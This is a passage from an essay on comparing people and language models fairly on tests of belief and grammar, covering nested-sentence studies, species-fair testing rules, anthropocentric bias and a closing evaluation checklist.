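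Yamin and colleagues allow for competing motives by letting the model have any preferences about the possible results, as long as those preferences are the same for every patient. A model that prefers false alarms to missed illnesses can therefore still pass. But a model might be more willing to diagnose older patients even when it considers them no more likely to be ill. If older patients are in fact ill more often, its decisions will contain extra information and it will fail. Yamin and colleagues accept this because, from the outside, such a preference looks the same as a belief about who is ill.

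A strong enough motive can also hide a belief completely. If developers train a model to refer every patient to a doctor, a tester cannot infer the model's credence from its referrals, just as a tester can learn little about whom a Capgras patient would search for if he never leaves his room. The tester then needs a choice that the motive does not influence, such as which of two patients the doctor should see first.

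## Nested sentences: when people and models were tested differently

Even a well-designed test can mislead if people and models take it under different conditions. The best-documented example involves sentences with one clause nested inside another, such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are rusty". "Holds" must agree with "man" and "are" with "keys", so a reader has to keep track of a singular subject and a plural one at once. Linguists in the tradition of Noam Chomsky regard the ability to nest clauses like this, in principle without limit, as a hallmark of human language.

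In *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) compared people with a small language model of an older type on Italian sentences of this kind. They gave the model each sentence up to the verb and checked whether it assigned a higher probability to the singular or the plural form. They also asked 61 psychology students in Milan to spot mistakes in sentences shown on a screen one word at a time. On the inner verb of the hardest sentences, the model did worse than chance because it usually matched the verb to the main subject, as in "the keys that the man near the cabinet hold". The students only just beat chance. Guessing would produce a result at least that far from chance about 3% of the time.

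*Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (2021) extended the test to four transformers, the type of network behind almost all current language models. They were nearly perfect when the inner subject stood next to its verb, as in "the keys that the man holds are". When the researchers added three words, such as "near the cabinet", the models fell below chance. According to Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, the researchers concluded that transformers are fundamentally limited in handling this kind of nesting. GPT-3, a much larger model, also failed to beat chance on these sentences. When Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2022) published the final paper, its title had become a question, *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?*

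### Giving the model some practice

Andrew Lampinen took up that question in *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?* (2023) and pointed out that the students and the models were tested under unequal conditions. The students received instructions and 80 practice sentences over two sessions. After every answer, the screen showed "Bravo!" or "Peccato..." ("Too bad..."). The models received only the beginning of a sentence, with nothing to indicate the task.

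Lampinen gave Chinchilla, a model from DeepMind, several example sentences before each test sentence. Millière reports that the model then did better than the students, even on the hardest sentences. It also did well on sentences nested more deeply than any the students had read. Lampinen then reanalysed the students' answers and found that, even after practice, they seemed to be near chance the first few times they met a difficult structure. Much of their small advantage over guessing may therefore have come from learning during the experiment.

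Most of Chinchilla's ability probably came from its training, because the examples did not change its weights and a few sentences are very little to learn grammar from. The students are at least as likely to have learned the rule during the test, since they got feedback on 540 sentences. Chinchilla was also much larger than the four transformers in the earlier study, which could explain some of its success. But size can't explain all of it, because GPT-3 was larger still and failed without examples.

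A later dispute shows that how researchers ask the question matters too. Dentella and colleagues asked three versions of GPT-3 outright whether sentences were grammatical. The models did poorly and tended to say yes. Hu and colleagues (2024) tested language models on the same sentences by pairing each correct one with a faulty version and checking which one the model gave a higher probability. The models now got nearly everything right except sentences with one clause in the middle of another, and people were near chance on those too. Dentella and colleagues objected that this comparison was also unfair, because nobody can measure such probabilities in a person, and the people had judged sentences one at a time. The objection is reasonable, since Hu's method does not give people and models the same task, though it is better for finding out what a model has learned about grammar.

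The results on nested sentences aren't directly about belief, since someone can believe that the keys are rusty and still get the verb wrong. But results on tests of belief also depend on how people are tested. In the Linda experiments by Charness and colleagues, students made far fewer errors when they could win money and discuss the question. Whether a model looks more or less coherent than people could therefore depend on whether the people were tested under those conditions.

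### Rules for a fair comparison

Psychologists who study infants and animals have faced this problem for decades. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they may just have poor control of their hands. When researchers showed them puppet shows, the babies stared longer at objects that floated without support, which suggests they expected the objects to fall. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone argues that testing machines requires the same care, and offers three rules for "species-fair" comparisons. His examples come from programs that recognise images.

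One rule is to give machines the limitations that people have. Tiny changes to a photograph, invisible to people, can make a program label a cat as a dog. This may be because human eyes don't pick up the changes, rather than because people and programs see in deeply different ways. Elsayed and colleagues therefore made the programs view pictures through a simulated retina. The changes then had to be larger to fool the programs, and they gave the cat features that looked doglike to people as well. People who saw the altered picture only briefly also tended to call it a dog.

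Researchers can also test people under a machine's limitations. Some programs confidently label meaningless striped patterns as "crossword puzzle". They can't answer "stripes" because they must choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such a list, the participants' choices matched the program's more often than chance would predict.

Sometimes a fair test requires different materials for people and models. Similarly, a psychologist studying how rewards affect learning would not use money to reward a rat. In one study, people could recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph, but their accuracy fell sharply when the patch was made slightly smaller. A program's accuracy declined more gradually. The researchers inferred that people rely on distinct features and programs do not. But they had chosen the patches by testing people. When Funke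 and colleagues chose patches by testing the program, its accuracy fell sharply too.

All three rules also apply to tests of belief. If people have to answer within five seconds, the model should answer without first reasoning in writing. People and the model should both be allowed to say "I don't know", or, less ideally, neither should. And a test of whether beliefs survive rewording should use claims that each participant has shown they know, even if this means asking a nurse about medicines and a model about the capitals of Europe.

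Testing people and models under fair conditions can confirm a difference between them as well as remove one. Firestone describes nine image-recognition networks that had to judge whether two simple shapes were the same. The labels, the pictures and the sharpness of human eyesight could not explain their poor results. On one problem that people learned from six examples, the best network was still no better than chance after a million examples. These networks were older than today's language models and had a different design.

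### An inflated picture of people

The students could barely handle these nested sentences, and only after practice, although the title "Unlike Humans" suggested that people can. The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined "anthropofabulation" for this kind of mistake, which *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* describes as scoring nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of human competence. The comparison is usually with an imaginary person who is alert, well informed and careful. Sokol and colleagues ran a similar risk when they contrasted models with people they had not tested.

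*Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes two further kinds of bias. One, "auxiliary oversight", is assuming that a model lacks an ability because it failed a test, when something else caused the failure. The paper distinguishes three possible causes.

The task may demand an extra skill. A model asked which is the better English sentence, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", has to know the grammar, but it also has to make a judgment about it and report that judgment as a number. Researchers who directly compared the probabilities of the two sentences often found better results. Puzzles such as "If ABC changes to ABE, what does MNO change to?" are a harder case. Models did well on these until researchers shuffled the alphabet. Critics concluded that the models could not really reason by analogy. Defenders replied that the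 shuffled version requires counting positions, which the models did badly without a programming tool.

The model may also have too little computation. One experimental model repeats an internal step before it answers, and researchers can set the number of repetitions. They gave it a sentence about someone who puts glow sticks in jars and needs larger jars because something is too big. The model answered that the jars were too big when it had few repetitions, and that the glow sticks were when it had more. A person who can solve a sum on paper but not in their head has a similar problem.

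The remaining cause is interference from another process. Small networks that learn to add numbers on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 is 2, can develop a method that works for every sum but still give wrong answers because answers they memorised earlier interfere. Later in training, the memorised answers fade and performance improves. Millière and Rathkopf compare this to a bilingual child who does badly on a vocabulary test because words from the other language intrude.

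Their other bias, "mechanistic chauvinism", is denying that a model's success is real because the model does not work as people do. A network that adds correctly by a reliable general method can still add, even if no person uses that method. A table of memorised sums would be different, because it would fail on any sum it did not contain. Similarly, storing "A is B" and "B is A" as separate records may seem odd, but the oddness counts against a model less than failing to use one of the records when needed.

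Millière and Rathkopf accept that research has to start with human abilities, but argue that it should not treat every human feature as a requirement. This addresses the possible objection that models can only be measured against people, because people are the only undisputed example of thinking in language.

Auxiliary oversight is a useful idea, but it could excuse any failure unless whoever blames an obstacle removes it and tests again. If models fail the shuffled-alphabet puzzles because they have trouble counting, a model with a counting tool should solve them. Lampinen's defence of models is convincing because he did something like this, and the failure went away.

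### Do mistakes show that there is no mind?

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, argue that ChatGPT has beliefs, desires and the rest of a mental life. They apply the parity argument to having a mind at all, and use the term "Performance–Existence Fallacy" for the mistake of treating poor performance as evidence that a system lacks mental or linguistic capacities. Small children burst into tears because an imaginary friend told them to, give irrelevant answers and make things up, and nobody doubts that they have thoughts. Adults remember events that never happened. Cappelen and Dever also imagine aliens with perfect memories who decide that people have no minds because people can't recall what they did 742 days ago. Later in the book they respond in the same way to models' false statements, failures of planning and fragile reasoning, all of which they say are found in people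 too.

Calling this inference a fallacy goes too far, because mistakes can be evidence. If a child got every addition wrong in a quiet room with plenty of time, we would conclude that the child couldn't add, but not that the child had no mind. Cappelen and Dever are right to reject the second conclusion, but an objection to model belief often needs only something like the first, since a model can lack a settled belief about one subject and have plenty about others.

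Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, examine the argument from mistakes more closely. They compare it to the reasoning of a tutor whose student gets excellent marks in arithmetic, then does no better than chance on tests set by other teachers. The tutor begins to suspect that the student memorised the answers. Similarly, if a model succeeds on one version of a task but fails on another that requires the same ability, that ability becomes a weaker explanation of its successes. They accept that this reasoning can work, but raise four difficulties.

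A model's failure may come from the form of its input rather than from poor reasoning. Models have been bad at counting the r's in "strawberry", for instance, but a model may receive the word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as separate letters.

People also make isolated errors of the same kind. Many say "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although they know it was Noah's Ark. Models have made a similar mistake with an old riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and the surgeon refuses to operate on the injured boy because "that boy is my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models gave that answer even when researchers changed the riddle so that the mother died in the crash. In both cases, a familiar question seems to trigger a familiar answer too quickly.

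The resemblance is suggestive, but a follow-up question would make it more informative. Someone who answered "two" to the Moses question will normally say "Noah" when asked who built the Ark, and notice the mistake. A tester could similarly ask the model who died in the crash. If it answers that the mother died and then corrects its first answer, it probably overlooked a detail. If it answers that the mother died but still gives her as the surgeon, the comparison with the Moses question is a much weaker defense of its answer.

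A tester who suspects memorisation needs new questions, but it isn't clear how new they have to be. Changing the names in a familiar story is hardly enough, while a completely different story may test something else. It is also unclear which failures matter, because that depends on what belief requires. People usually feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts what they believe. If this discomfort is part of believing, a model that never feels it has no beliefs, however well it reasons, but if belief requires only choosing actions that suit the circumstances, even a chess program has beliefs.

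Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that failures of this kind do not decisively rule out model minds. That seems right, but failures could still make model minds less probable. As they state the argument, failures should only make us less confident that the model has the ability. How much less confident depends partly on how often people fail in the same way.

### Why equal scores may not mean equal minds

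People attribute minds too readily, and anyone trying to avoid the opposite mistake, anthropocentric bias, can easily do the same. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple chatbot that mostly turned users' remarks back into questions, and some users treated it as if it understood them. Grzankowski and colleagues mention ELIZA as a case where first impressions mislead, but they still think the widespread habit of attributing beliefs to language models gives some support to doing so. That support looks weak, because if people attribute understanding to both ELIZA and ChatGPT, the habit is little help in deciding which of them has it.

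Models' training data also includes the tests and a great deal of discussion about how people do on them. A model can therefore give right answers without having the ability being tested, as Jev's results on the original and edited Linda problems suggest. It can also make human-looking mistakes. A model trained on many accounts of people choosing the feminist bank teller might choose her because the people in those accounts do, and we could learn very little from that error about how the model judges probability.

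Even without copying, the same mistake can have different causes. In the Italian experiment, both the students and the model made more errors on the inner verb than on the outer one. The model did so because the tiny part of its network that tracked whether a distant subject was singular or plural could not track two such subjects at once. When Lakretz and colleagues switched off two of the 1,300 units in each of 20 such models, average accuracy on some sentences with plural subjects fell to chance. If people had the same limitation, moving the inner subject further from its verb should have greatly increased their errors, as it did the model's. The students' errors did increase, but not by enough to rule out chance, so their similar mistakes may have had a different cause.

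More generally, the same score can justify different conclusions because we have plenty of evidence besides psychologists' tests that people have beliefs. Each of us has our own case to go on, and other people have similar brains and bodies, learned to speak as we did, and spend their lives acting on what they seem to think. Suppose, with invented figures, that failing a test halves the odds that a system has beliefs. If the odds for a person start at a million to one, they fall to 500,000 to one, which leaves almost no doubt. If the odds for a model start at even, they fall to one to two, which lowers the probability from 50% to 33%. The failure is equally strong evidence in both cases, but it changes the probability much more for the model. So someone can consistently excuse people for a mistake and remain doubtful about a model that makes the same one.

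A defender of models might answer with an example from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, which Grzankowski and colleagues quote. If we had exchanged letters with someone for a lifetime, we would be sure that they had a mind without ever seeing them, so it would be arbitrary to change our view on learning that the writer was a machine. But we are so sure about a pen-pal partly because we assume a person is writing the letters. Learning otherwise would remove that part of the evidence. The letters would still count as evidence, and a lifetime of them might be enough to show that the writer had a mind.

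### A checklist for testing people and models

Anyone comparing people and models on a test of belief could use the following list.

- **Test real people on the same questions.** Do not assume that they would get everything right, or borrow their scores from an experiment with different questions.
- **Match the preparation.** Give both the same instructions, examples and feedback. Report the first few answers separately, since people may be learning as they go.
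- **Match the time and tools.** If the model can reason in writing, give people paper and enough time to use it.
- **Match the memory.** Say whether each can see its earlier answers. People will remember some of theirs, so leave days between related questions or let the model see its own.
- **Offer the same answers.** Include "I don't know", and "neither" where it makes sense.
- **Check for a belief to test.** Before testing whether a belief survives rewording or pressure, make sure that the person or model gives a steady answer without them.
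- **Write new questions.** Include some that look like a famous problem but have a different answer, and ask people those as well.
- **Test every excuse.** If an obstacle might explain a failure, remove it and try again, for people as well as for models. Check successes for shortcuts in the same way.
- **Compare the mistakes as well as the scores.** Change something that should matter only if the two have the same cause, as Lakretz and colleagues did by lengthening the inner clause.
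- **Score both by the same rule.** If a model fails when it gives one bad answer in five attempts, give people five attempts and fail them for one bad answer too.
- **Decide beforehand what would count against belief.** Otherwise it is too easy to call a person's failure a slip and a model's failure a sign that nothing is there.
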